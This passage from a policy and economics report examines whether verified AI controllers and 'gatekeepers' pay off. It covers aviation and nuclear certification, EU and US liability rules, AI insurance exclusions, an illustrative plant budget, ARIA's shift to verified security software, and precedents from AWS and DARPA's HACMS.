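*EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* (Bailey, 2025) reports that a second proposal, planned for 2026, would adapt the specifications to each area of aviation. In September 2026, EASA (2026) was still presenting the first proposal to other countries' aviation authorities as a notice of proposed amendment. An American report published three months earlier, *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), describes uncertainty about how to certify learned components with confidence.

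The closest thing to a DO-178C for machine learning is a standard that the standards bodies SAE and EUROCAE are writing together, called ARP6983 in America and ED-324 in Europe. EUROCAE opened a draft to comment in August 2025, and slides from that month by SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) give June 2026 as the target for publication. The first version will not cover most of the controllers discussed so far. According to The Air Current, an aviation news service, it applies only to models that have stopped learning and that developers trained by supervised learning, meaning on examples with known answers. This excludes reinforcement learning, the usual way to train a controller. EUROCAE's *WG-114* lists a study of what the standard would need to add for reinforcement learning, with a target date of June 2027.

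Nuclear regulators have gone less far. In September 2024 the Canadian, British and US regulators published a joint paper on AI. Nuclear Engineering International's *UK regulators issue nuclear AI guidelines* summarises its approach as managing AI according to how bad a failure would be and how independently the system acts. But the regulators state in the paper that it represents neither requirements nor guidance (CNSC, ONR and NRC, 2024). A project by the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency found that justifying AI technically is still a challenge, and that being able to explain an AI's decisions is not enough where the consequences are serious, according to ANS's *OECD NEA project gets ahead of AI use in nuclear industry*.

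A gatekeeper might avoid part of this gap. Its checking program and backup controller can be ordinary code, which DO-178C and DO-333 already cover, so a manufacturer could try to certify those to a high level and treat the AI as an untrusted component. Airbus won acceptance for unit proof before the standard provided for it, which suggests that regulators will consider such arguments. However, each manufacturer would have to negotiate its own case, and ONR tells British assessors to consider novelty when they judge a system's reliability.

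### Demand from rules and demand from savings

In all three industries, a rule first obliged somebody to show that the software was safe, and proof then competed with other ways of showing it. A saving made in those conditions is real, but it may disappear along with the rule. Suppose a standard obliges a company to run tests that cost £5 million, and a proof that satisfies the same standard costs £4 million. The company buys the proof and saves £1 million. Without the standard, it would choose to spend only £2 million on testing, and the proof would cost twice as much as the tests it replaced. (These figures are illustrative.)

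Airbus and Dassault are probably in this position. RATP comes closer to paying for proof on its merits, because it financed the tools before any standard recommended them and kept checking software that its suppliers had already validated. Medicines regulation works more like Darlington, because income can't start until approval, and a proof that brings that date forward can be worth far more than it costs. Companies that buy verification with no regulator to satisfy would be better evidence of voluntary demand.

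AI has already cut the cost of proving small pieces of critical software by a factor of roughly 10 to 40. If the £4 million proof cost a tenth as much, the company would pay £400,000, which is less than it would spend on testing even if regulators didn't require it. Demand for proofs would then come from savings rather than regulation, at least for the tests that a proof can replace. Airbus still tests how its software behaves on the real hardware, and RATP's 400 criticisms concerned specifications, which a cheaper proof would not improve.

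The precedents also cover less than a verified controller would need. At Airbus, on Line 14 and at Darlington, engineers compared software with a written description of what it should do, but did not prove that the whole aircraft, railway or reactor would stay safe. Bonvoisin considered safety-critical railway software almost mastered by 2016, but said this was "by far, not the case for the system level". RATP had only just begun a project to formalise the safety argument for a whole train control system. Railways are easier to model than most plants, because trains stay on the track and the operator knows where every signal is. A verified controller for a power grid or a bioreactor would have to begin with the system-level problem, and these industries offer much less evidence of what a proof at that level costs or what anyone will pay for it.

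## Liability rules and insurance prices

Most factories and warehouses can install a new controller without asking a safety regulator. The law affects them mainly after an accident, when it determines who pays for the harm. If a proof changes who pays or lowers insurance premiums, an operator has a reason to buy the proof even when it adds nothing to output.

### Negligence and strict liability

Under *negligence*, a company pays for an accident only if it failed to take reasonable care. Under one common test, known in American law as the Hand formula after Judge Learned Hand, a company should take a precaution if it costs less than the expected harm it prevents. As an illustration, suppose a plant has a 1% chance each year of an accident that would do £50 million of harm to its neighbours, and a verified controller would cut that chance to 0.2%. The controller would prevent 0.8% × £50 million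 = £400,000 of expected harm a year. Reasonable care would therefore require the controller if its model and proof cost £300,000 a year, but not if they cost £500,000.

Under *strict liability*, the company pays for an accident however careful it was, so a proof helps only if it makes accidents rarer. The table shows what the plant can expect to pay each year, including £300,000 for the proof where it has one.

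| Rule | Without a proof | With a proof | Gain from the proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | £500,000 | £400,000 | £100,000 |
| Negligence, if courts expect a proof | £500,000 | £300,000 | £200,000 |
| Negligence, if courts accept ordinary testing | £0 | £300,000 | −£300,000 |

In the second row, a company with a proof has taken due care, so it pays nothing for the accidents that still happen. The third row is probably closer to most plants' situation today, because courts consider, but aren't bound by, what similar companies do, and hardly any of those companies have a proof.

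The case for requiring a proof also depends on what cheaper precautions are available. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) describes the efficient level of care as the point where a little more precaution costs as much as it benefits society. If a £5,000 cut-out switch already reduces the plant's risk to 0.3%, the proof prevents only another £50,000 of expected harm a year, and a court would have little reason to demand the proof. But proofs about software are now much cheaper, so courts may come to expect them for faults in code.

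### How a proof could help or hurt its maker in court

A proof is good evidence of care in court, because the other side's expert can run the proof checker and get the same result. But if a tank's temperature exceeds 90 °C despite a valid proof that the controller would prevent this, one of the proof's assumptions must have been false, and the two sides will then argue about the assumptions.

A verified controller's assumptions are in writing. The tank's file states that unpredictable changes never exceed half a degree a minute. If the maintenance log records a surge of 0.8 degrees two years before the accident, an injured worker's lawyer can easily show that the assumption was false by comparing the two documents. The maker of an ordinary controller may have relied on the same assumption without writing it down, which would be harder to prove. The specification also creates a legal risk.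 If it limits the chance of a death to 1 in 10,000, it shows that the maker accepted that chance, and a jury may hold this against the maker even if the limit was sensible.

A maker could protect itself by making demanding assumptions, for example that the operator keeps every sensor accurate to a tenth of a degree. Almost any accident would then be the operator's fault. The contract may also let the operator claim little from the maker. According to *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a report by the Washington think tank CSIS, AI suppliers typically limit what they owe a business customer to 12 months of fees. If the plant pays £200,000 a year for its controller, the supplier would owe at most that amount towards a £50 million loss.

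### The EU's revised Product Liability Directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* makes manufacturers liable for harm from defective products without proof of carelessness, and it counts software as a product. A company that develops a controller for its own use also counts as a manufacturer. The directive covers products that reach the market or enter service after 8 December 2026. Earlier products stay under the 1985 rules.

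A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts have to consider, among other things, whether the product can keep learning after sale and, if its purpose is to prevent damage, whether it failed to do so. Preventing damage seems to be a gatekeeper's purpose, so a court might judge a gatekeeper that let a dangerous command through more severely than an ordinary controller. However, a product is not defective merely because a better one exists, so verified controllers do not by themselves make unverified ones defective.

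The injured person has to prove the defect, the harm and the link between them, but the directive makes this easier. Courts presume a defect if the maker withholds relevant evidence, or if the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm or obviously malfunctions. They can also presume a defect when technical complexity makes it excessively hard to prove and the claimant shows that a defect is likely. The maker may rebut any of these presumptions, and a formal proof could be most valuable here. It would let the maker show that the controller obeyed its specification and look for the cause elsewhere, instead of having to argue about the inside of a neural network. The proof won't help if the cause is a world model that the same maker supplied.

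Two defences matter for verified controllers:

- *Compliance.* A maker escapes liability if the defect results from obeying a legal requirement. A voluntary certificate is not enough, and neither, probably, is a rule that merely permits something. Spain's grid rules allowed 435 kV but did not require anyone to run the grid that high.
- *State of the art.* A maker also escapes if scientific and technical knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect. The test is what anyone could have discovered, so better verification tools may weaken this defence for makers who don't use them. EU countries can keep existing laws that remove the defence, and can remove it for particular types of product.

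Makers can usually avoid liability for defects that arise after sale, but not if the cause is their own software update or the lack of a safety update they could have supplied. A maker may therefore still be liable for a world model that goes out of date. An operator who fits a stronger heating element without the maker's involvement takes on a manufacturer's liability if the change counts as substantial. People can bring claims up to ten years after a product reaches the market, or 25 years for injuries that are slow to appear, so someone has to keep the model, the proof and a working checker for at least that long.

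Under the directive, only individuals can claim compensation, and only for injury and for damage to property or data that they don't use purely for work. Electricity counts as a product, so a household could in principle claim for a refrigerator destroyed by a voltage surge, but a factory could not use the directive to recover lost production. The directive may also change less than its wording suggests. Law professor Andrea Bertolini, quoted by CSIS, says the revision keeps the limitations that made the 1985 version largely ineffective.

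### Fault rules in Europe and safe harbours in America

A companion law, the AI Liability Directive, would have adapted national rules on fault to AI. The European Commission proposed it in 2022, but one committee of the European Parliament considered it premature and unnecessary (*AI liability directive*). The Commission withdrew the proposal, and the formal notice appeared on 6 October 2025 (EAPIL, *European Commission Withdraws Proposals on Assignments of Claims and AI Liability*, 2025). Socialist and Green members of the Parliament called for a new liability law in October 2026, while the centre-right argued that the EU's AI Act was enough (Stanciuc, *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, 2026). For now, a European who claims that a company used AI carelessly has to rely on national law.

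British law is less favourable to claimants than the new directive. A 2025 Ada Lovelace Institute study, cited by CSIS, found that British law mostly does not treat AI as a product. An injured person generally has to prove negligence, and the AI industry has no settled standard of care for judging the maker's conduct. A published proof could help to set that standard.

Some American states are going further and attaching legal benefits to certified AI. CSIS describes three schemes, in which licensed private organisations would check AI systems:

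| State | Status | Benefit of certification |
|---|---|---|
| Connecticut | Law signed in June 2026, pilot from July 2027 | Defined weight as evidence in civil cases |
| Ohio | Bill in committee in August 2026 | Courts presume no liability for the certified risk, unless there is clear evidence of intentional misconduct or of misleading the certifier |
| California | Bill | A liability safe harbour |

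A CSIS report sponsored by the non-profit Fathom recommends this model, which Fathom developed. Connecticut lets the licensed organisations set the technical criteria, so the value of a mathematical proof there will depend on what they require.

A safe harbour could reduce the demand for proofs. Suppose an audit costs the plant £50,000 a year and the certificate removes 90% of its £500,000 expected liability, for a net gain of £400,000 a year. A proof could then save the plant at most the remaining £50,000, less than the £300,000 it costs. The plant would have a financial reason to pay for a proof only if auditors required one or gave stronger protection to companies that had one.

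### What a proof could save on the premium

In its simplest form, an insurance premium is the expected loss plus a *loading*, an addition that pays for the insurer's costs, its profit and its uncertainty. With a loading of 30%, cover for the plant's £50 million accident costs

1% × £50 million × 1.3 = £650,000 a year

If the insurer accepts that the verified controller reduces the risk to 0.2%, the premium falls to £130,000, saving £520,000 a year. That saving is worth about £3.2 million over ten years, discounted at 10%. The annual saving is nearly nine times the £60,000 that the learned controller earned over MPC in the reactor example.

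But the insurer has to believe the 0.2% figure, which comes from a proof rather than a record of claims. The figure depends on a world model that the operator or its supplier built and that the insurer may not be able to judge. Suppose the insurer sees two equally likely cases: the figure is right, or the model is wrong and the risk is still 1%. It will price the plant at the average risk, 0.6%, and may raise the loading because it is less sure.

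| What the insurer believes | Loading | Premium | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| The risk is 0.2% | 30% | £130,000 | £520,000 |
| The risk is equally likely to be 0.2% or 1% | 30% | £390,000 | £260,000 |
| The risk is equally likely to be 0.2% or 1% | 100% | £600,000 | £50,000 |

Ten accident-free years at one plant would raise the insurer's confidence in the lower figure from 50% to only 52%, because even a plant with a 1% yearly risk has about a 90% chance of going ten years without an accident. Five accident-free years at 100 similar plants would raise that confidence to 98%.

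But similar plants can fail together. *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026) gives the example of a badly calibrated AI vision system that passes an entire defective production run, so one error leads to thousands of claims. If the 100 plants fail independently, an insurer with £150 million in reserve can pay for three accidents in a year, which is enough in all but about one year in 18,000. If they share a world model with a flaw that could cause accidents at all of them in the same year, the insurer would need £5 billion. At a cost of 5% a year, that capital adds £2.5 million to each plant's yearly premium, compared with £75,000 if the plants fail independently. This is an extreme case, but it shows that sharing one model across many sites to reduce modelling costs can make insurance more expensive.

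### What might persuade an insurer

*The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) lists criteria for an insurable risk, including that losses are random and that their probability and severity can be assessed. According to CSIS, the most fundamental problem with insuring AI is that insurers cannot see how their customers use it or whether the claimed safeguards exist. A proof certificate solves only part of this problem, because an insurer can check the proof but not the world model it relies on.

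Operating records could fill some of that gap. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026) studies how to estimate insured losses from an AI agent's observed behaviour and the setting it works in. A gatekeeper would produce suitable records, such as how often the backup took over and how close each reading came to the model's limits. The plant might have hundreds of these near misses a year but only one accident a century. An insurer would see from them whether the model is drifting, though a rare accident may have a cause that never appears in the near misses.

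An insurer could also make the proof's assumptions conditions of the policy, so that it might refuse to pay if the operator had changed the equipment or switched off the monitor. These conditions would limit *moral hazard*, the tendency to take less care when someone else is paying. But an accident at a plant with a valid proof usually means that an assumption failed, so a policy that excluded every such failure would be very cheap but would almost never pay out.

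### AI exclusions and specialist cover

Many insurers currently prefer to avoid the question. Older business policies often cover accidents involving AI because they don't mention it, which lawyers call "silent AI". In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard wording for American insurers, introduced three optional exclusions. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) explains that two remove cover for injury and property damage arising from generative AI. The third, Insurance Services Office's *Exclusion* (2025), removes cover only for "personal and advertising injury", which matters less to a factory.

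These forms define generative AI to include any learning system that is trained on data and can create "content or responses", so an insurer might argue that a heater setting is a response. No leading court case has yet shown how judges will read this wording. Proving a controller safe would not help, because the exclusion depends on the technology and not on its safety. The insurer W. R. Berkley wrote a broader exclusion for some specialist policies, such as those protecting company directors. It applies to any "actual or alleged" use of AI, so a claimant's accusation might be enough to remove cover.

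More than 60 American insurance groups have applied to use AI exclusions, according to CSIS, and by April 2026 state regulators had approved over 80% of the requests from large insurers' subsidiaries. Some insurers may not use the exclusions once approved. AIG, for example, has said that it has no current plans to. The chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh warned in October that a broad exclusion could cause "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*). Some British insurers are instead adding explicit AI cover to their policies, according to Law360's *UK Carriers Tackle 'Silent AI' In Policy Updates*.

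If exclusions do spread, a verified controller could be worth more than a lower premium, because an operator that cannot insure an ordinary AI controller may not use one at all. So far, though, specialist insurers ask for other evidence. CSIS describes several products:

- Munich Re agrees an accuracy or error rate with the customer and pays if the AI performs worse.
- Armilla covers errors and underperformance, up to $25 million per customer.
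- The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) covers up to $50 million, and requires certification to its own standard and independent tests every quarter.

None of these conditions, as CSIS describes them, is a mathematical proof. Tests suit Munich Re's product because an error rate can be measured every month, so the insurer soon learns whether its price was right. It can't check its price this way for an accident expected once in 500 years, so a proof would be more useful there, though the proof's accuracy would also be harder to confirm. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) also favours audits, realistic performance tests and repeated technical checks over yearly questionnaires. An insurer could add proofs to that list, but an operator that wants cover today would probably get more for its money from tests.

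### Evidence from fire, cars and cyber insurance

Insurers have rewarded safety measures before. CSIS points to the National Fire Protection Association, which fire insurers founded in 1896 and whose model codes most American states and towns have adopted. Insurers grade how strictly each community enforces the codes and set prices accordingly. Car insurers have funded a crash-testing institute since 1959, and its ratings have influenced vehicle design for decades. In both cases, insurers could inspect the safety measure or test it repeatedly, and fires and crashes are common enough to show whether it works. Insurers could also inspect or test a verified controller, but if it guards against a rare accident, there will be too few accidents to show whether it works.

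Cyber insurance is a closer comparison, because the threat changes quickly and insurers cannot easily inspect a customer's systems. It took about 20 years to grow from a niche product into a standard one. Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff conclude in a 2025 study, cited by CSIS, that cyber insurance largely failed to improve security. Insurers competed on price and breadth of cover, asked for few safeguards and enforced them inconsistently. If AI insurers compete in the same way, an operator with a proof might pay about the same premium as a rival without one.

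### Losses that the premium leaves out

A premium reflects only what the insurer might have to pay. If the plant's policy stops at £20 million, the verified controller reduces the premium by £208,000 a year instead of £520,000, which is no longer enough to pay for a £300,000 proof. The other £30 million of damage from each accident would fall on the company or, if it could not pay, on its neighbours. Trout lists such "judgment-proof" companies, whose assets are smaller than the harm they could cause, among the main reasons that liability alone leads to too little care. An uninsured company with £20 million in assets would value the same reduction in risk at only £160,000 a year, although the reduction prevents £400,000 of expected harm a year.

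Companies do not pay for some of the harm they cause. Shops and factories bore much of the cost of the Iberian blackout, and a grid operator that does not have to compensate them has no reason to insure against their losses. The prospect of a government rescue has a similar effect. CSIS proposes a federal backstop for AI catastrophes modelled on American nuclear insurance, in which the operator and then the whole industry pay before the government does. Because companies would pay first, they would keep some of their incentive to prevent accidents.

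Trout argues that insurers could do most to reduce harm from catastrophic accidents that hurt outsiders, which customers and competition give companies little reason to prevent. But Trout thinks insurers are unlikely to play this role for the companies building the most advanced AI unless a law requires those companies to insure against such accidents. Trout works for AIUC, which sells AI insurance and might gain from such a law. The same reasoning applies to a power grid or a chemical plant, and it is a reason to doubt that operators will adopt verified controllers voluntarily. Where a proof would prevent the most harm to other people, an operator may get a lower premium for it only if the law requires the operator to buy insurance.

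## Adding up a deployment and comparing it with the adoption record

An operator that has priced the model, the specification, the proof, certification and insurance can add them up into one budget. The example below does this for an invented plant, using illustrative figures. Most of the evidence on how real buyers have behaved comes from software companies rather than from power grids or factories.

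### One plant's budget

| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| Yearly gain over the best alternative | £6.0m |
| Yearly saving on insurance | £0.5m |
| Yearly upkeep of the model and proof | −£1.5m |
| **Net income per year of operation** | **£5.0m** |
| World model | £8m |
| Specification | £3m |
| Proof and certification | £9m |
| **Total upfront cost** | **£20m** |

The operator pays the £20 million at the start and waits three years before it can switch the controller on. The controller then runs from year four to the end of year ten, when the equipment becomes obsolete. At a discount rate of 8%, those seven years of income are worth

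£5m × (1/1.08⁴ + 1/1.08⁵ + … + 1/1.08¹⁰) = £5m × 4.133 = £20.7m

The NPV is therefore about £0.7 million. The project returns roughly 8.5% a year, so a company that requires 10% would turn it down.

The profit disappears if the yearly gain is £160,000, or less than 3%, lower than expected. Without the insurance saving, the operator loses £1.4 million, and a cautious operator would leave that saving out because specialist insurers currently ask for tests rather than proofs. If the operator can pay in three equal instalments, at the end of each of the first three years, the NPV rises to £3.5 million.

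### What improves the result most

| Change to the budget | Value of income | Upfront cost | NPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | £20.7m | £20.0m | £0.7m |
| £5m of the proof work becomes 90% cheaper | £20.7m | £15.5m | £5.2m |
| Operation starts after one year instead of three | £28.9m | £20.0m | £8.9m |
| A second site reuses 70% of the upfront work | £20.7m | £6.0m | £14.7m |

The price cut in the second row is roughly what AI has already achieved for proofs of small pieces of critical software. It helps a good deal, but the operator still pays £15.5 million. Starting two years earlier is worth £8.3 million, slightly more than the operator would save by cutting the entire £9 million cost of proof and certification by 90%.

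That ranking depends on the equipment having a fixed end date, so that starting earlier adds two years of income. If the controller ran for seven years regardless of when it started, starting earlier would only bring the same income forward. The NPV would then be £4.1 million, and cheaper proofs would help more than a shorter delay.

The second site looks best, but only a company that has a second site and has already paid for the first can benefit. The assumption of 70% reuse is also optimistic for many plants. At the Berkeley office, preparation and deployment took 54% of the labour on the MPC project, and most of that work would have to be repeated in another building. If a second plant could reuse only the other 46%, its NPV would be about £9.9 million, not far above the gain from a shorter delay. If it could reuse less than about 41%, the shorter delay would give the better result. The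 calculation also assumes that the second site has no better alternative than the first had, which may not be true if conventional optimisers improve in the meantime.

### Signs of a bad case

A budget like this can look profitable because of what it leaves out, and the most expensive omission is usually a fair baseline. Suppose the £6 million is the gain over current operations, and well-tuned MPC would provide £4 million of it after its own costs. The verified controller then adds only £2 million a year, its net income falls to £1 million, and the project loses £15.9 million. If a proposal compares the controller only with existing operations, the operator should ask an MPC supplier for a quote.

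Upkeep is easy to miss because a model and a proof look like one-time purchases. Leaving out the £1.5 million a year makes the NPV appear to be £6.9 million. If upkeep turns out to be £3 million a year, the NPV is actually −£5.5 million. A plant that changes its equipment often should expect the higher upkeep cost. If no one is named as responsible for updating the model, the budget probably omits upkeep altogether.

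The third warning is a specification that nobody has signed. One more year of negotiation turns the £0.7 million profit into a £3 million loss. The parties may also never agree. If there is a one in four chance that they don't, and the operator commits the full £20 million before they do, its expected loss is £4.5 million. It does better to spend £3 million on the specification first and the other £17 million only if the parties agree. If they take two years to decide and the model and proof take one more, its expected profit is £1.6 million.

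### How ARIA's programme changed course

ARIA set out to find operators for whom such a budget would work. The August 2024 call from Dalrymple's programme offered £5.4 million for the first phase, or about £540,000 for each of roughly ten application teams, for projects of 12 to 15 months. ARIA planned to choose the teams for the second phase, worth a little over £8 million, in early 2026.

The same call deliberately excluded verified software. ARIA considered it very suitable for a simplified gatekeeper, because a program needs no world model beyond its specification. But ARIA's mission is to change what people think is possible or valuable, and it judged that the AI community already recognised the value of verified software, so it chose to fund physical systems, where the value of verification was still in doubt.

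ARIA first cut a different branch, the £18 million for machine learning. In ARIA's November 2025 interview, Dalrymple recalls that shortly before applications closed, he said he would probably choose none of the candidates. General-purpose AI was about to gain many of the abilities the chosen team was supposed to develop. ARIA's chief technology officer asked, "What if we just stop it right now?", and the chief executive agreed.

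The second phase of physical applications was cancelled next. According to Dalrymple's programme page, ARIA let existing projects run to their planned end and considered extensions for a few teams that had made exceptional progress. Dalrymple became a technical adviser and Ammann took over as director. Under the thesis that replaced Dalrymple's in May 2026, the £18 million moved to general tools for modelling and proof, and cybersecurity became the top priority because early consensus on gatekeepers was now less likely.

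In the same month, Dalrymple's former programme opened a new call offering £20 million for verified security software, nearly one and a half times what the two phases of physical applications would have received together. Each team gets about £2.5 million to £3.5 million and works in eight-week cycles. The team builds and verifies software for six weeks, a separate "red team" of hired attackers tries to break it for one week, and the last week is spent choosing the next target. ARIA has since funded eight projects and is accepting further proposals until 31 October 2026, according to Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA*.

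The call justifies the choice partly by its economic value. It estimates that cyberattacks cost several trillion pounds a year and that 30–40% of this comes from software flaws rather than tricks such as phishing. It concludes that a robust solution would be worth at least £1 trillion a year. Like the figures for wasted vaccines, this estimate covers all losses of one kind, and eight teams will prevent only a small part of them.

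### Why ARIA changed course

ARIA says that AI improved faster than it had expected. Dalrymple says that each of the last four or five leading models had exceeded his forecasts. This is a good reason for closing the machine-learning branch, since there is little point in paying to develop abilities that will soon be commercially available. It is a weaker reason for dropping power grids and drug factories, because better AI should also make their formal models and proofs cheaper.

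According to the programme's web page, the physical projects were meant to demonstrate a safer way to release powerful AI, in which customers would receive verified products instead of open access to a chat system. This plan assumed that developers might keep their most dangerous models off the open market. Once developers had released such models anyway, the demonstration lost much of its purpose, and defending software against attacks became more urgent. On this account, the pivot came from a failed assumption about AI developers and is little evidence of what a plant would pay for a verified controller.

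Dalrymple also mentions quicker feedback in information technology. Software has no physical or living system to model, and removing the £8 million for the world model from the illustrative plant's budget raises its NPV to £8.7 million. Starting after one year as well raises it to £16.9 million. A software team can also learn from its mistakes every eight weeks, whereas a physical project might need a whole season of operation. That faster feedback may have been reason enough for a programme that ends in late 2027 to choose information technology.

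Of the possible explanations for the cancellation, weak demand would most undermine the economic claim, but there is little evidence for it. ARIA doesn't mention demand in its account of the decision. An operator ready to sign a contract would have been a strong reason to keep the second phase, so the cancellation is slight evidence that there wasn't one. But ARIA cancelled the competition before any team could present its customers, and it still names energy balancing, supply chains and clinical trials as areas where it may demonstrate its tools. The May 2026 thesis also leaves open another call for applications in 2027. Faster AI progress and quicker feedback together seem enough to explain the cancellation, though they don't rule out weak demand.

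The programme planned to test whether firms would adopt verified controllers, but abandoned the test before it began. No application team, including HASH, appears to have put one into production. SAGEflex, a project to coordinate millions of electric vehicles, heat pumps and batteries on the British grid, aims to develop a framework and benchmarks (University of Oxford, 2025). ARIA asked for this in the first phase, so the lack of a working product is no sign that these teams failed. Success in cybersecurity would not show whether firms would adopt verified controllers, because it would confirm the value of something that ARIA already considered valuable in 2024.

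### What Amazon gained from verified software

Amazon Web Services (AWS), the cloud computing company, offers the best evidence that a firm will pay for proofs of its own accord. Every time a customer's program asks to read a file or start a machine, an AWS authorization engine decides whether the customer's rules allow it. The engine makes more than a billion of these decisions a second for over 200 services. As Chakarov, Geldenhuys and colleagues, in *Formally Verified Cloud-Scale Authorization*, recount, AWS decided in 2019 that reviews and tests no longer gave it enough confidence to keep changing the engine quickly. It spent four years writing a verified replacement:

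1. Engineers worked out from the old engine's code and documents what it did, and wrote this down as a formal specification. They proved 52 properties that it ought to have, for example that a rule forbidding something always overrides a rule allowing it.
2. They wrote a fast new engine in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, and proved that it met the specification.
3. They built a translator that turned the result into readable Java, so that the staff who ran the old engine could review it.
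4. They ran the new engine alongside the old one on real requests throughout 2023, without acting on its answers, and investigated every difference.

The new engine went into service in early 2024 without incident and makes decisions three times as fast as the old one. If the old engine's computing had cost £9 million a year (an illustrative figure), the speed-up would save £6 million a year, the same as the yearly gain in the plant's budget.

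Some of that gain might have come without a proof, since the old engine had been in use for about a decade and a careful but unverified rewrite might also have been faster. But AWS would have found such a rewrite harder to trust, and the proofs let it keep changing the engine quickly after launch. AWS's *An unexpected discovery* reports that verified code often runs faster than the code it replaces, partly because engineers fix bugs along the way that had been slowing the old code down.

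*Systems Correctness Practices at AWS*, by Brooker and Desai, gives examples in which checking and speed are more closely linked. One team made RSA, a widely used encryption method, up to 94% faster on an AWS processor and proved that the faster code was still correct. At that speed, the same work takes about half the processor time. Another team modelled how the Aurora database confirms a transaction and found that it could do so with one and a half network round trips instead of two. Brooker and Desai explain that engineers who look after such systems are naturally cautious, and that a formal check lets them try bolder designs. Proponents of verified controllers hope for the same effect in a reactor or on a power line.

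These are all the company's own accounts, and none gives the cost of the work. They are still better evidence than a forecast, because AWS has kept paying for formal methods for some 15 years, though no rule required it to verify these systems. AWS uses full proofs selectively. Brooker and Desai describe them as worth the large investment for critical security boundaries, but much of the company's other checking relies on cheaper methods, such as simulated faults and random inputs. They name the steep learning curve and the need for specialists as the main obstacles to wider use.

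AWS has advantages that few plants share. It owns the machines, so it keeps the savings, and it uses one engine for hundreds of services, much as if a plant's controller were reused at hundreds of other sites. AWS could also check its specification against the old engine. By launch, the old and new engines had agreed on 10¹⁵ real requests. Earlier rounds of comparison had exposed rare cases that the specification described wrongly, which no proof would have revealed.

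By the 3/N rule, even a test this large shows only that the engines disagree on fewer than about three requests in 10¹⁵, which at a billion requests a second could still mean a disagreement every four days. A plant could never collect that much evidence. It also has no old controller that gives the right answer for comparison, because nobody can observe what would have happened to the tank at a different heater setting.

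Proofs were also only part of the work. Chakarov and colleagues attribute a third of the effort to the specification, proofs and code, a third to the translator, and a third to testing and validation. If AI had made the proofs free, AWS would still have had to pay for well over two thirds of the project.

### HACMS and the helicopter test

The most striking public demonstration of verified software came from DARPA, the American military research agency. Its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems programme (HACMS) tested whether formal methods could protect vehicles from remote attack. *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) describes the main trials, on a small quadcopter and on Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter that can also carry pilots.

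A red team spent six weeks attacking the original vehicles, with full access to their code. It found serious weaknesses in all of them and could take over the quadcopter in flight. Researchers then rewrote much of the quadcopter's software and proved, among other things, that it would reject any message without valid credentials. The red team attacked the quadcopter for another six weeks and did not break in.

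In the next, harder test, the researchers put an unverified camera program on each aircraft, separated from the flight-critical software by the verified seL4 kernel, and gave the attackers full control of the unverified part. The attackers destroyed the camera program while the quadcopter was flying but could not affect the flight. The helicopter's safety pilot noticed no difference in handling with the new software.

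This supports the idea behind the gatekeeper, that a small verified part can contain a large untrusted one. HACMS later added a closer equivalent, a verified monitor that overrides other commands to keep the aircraft inside a permitted area. But the proofs covered software, and the programme assumed that the hardware worked correctly. Sensors, momentum and wind also affect whether a real helicopter stays inside the area, so a verified controller's world model would have to cover them.

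HACMS is weaker evidence of voluntary demand, because the government paid for it. In its last phase, researchers studied how to use the methods in military robots, satellites and other systems. Fisher and colleagues hoped that military buyers would first require proofs, and that suppliers who had learned to provide them would then offer them in civilian products such as insulin pumps.

They also expected full proofs of correctness to remain too expensive for some industries unless regulation, liability or insurance required them. Cheaper AI-written proofs have weakened that forecast since 2017, particularly for small programs. At the time, firms voluntarily adopted more modest tools. Facebook, for instance, ran an automatic checker called INFER on every code change. It took less than ten minutes per change and ruled out only two common kinds of error, which made it practical to use without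 anyone agreeing on a full specification.
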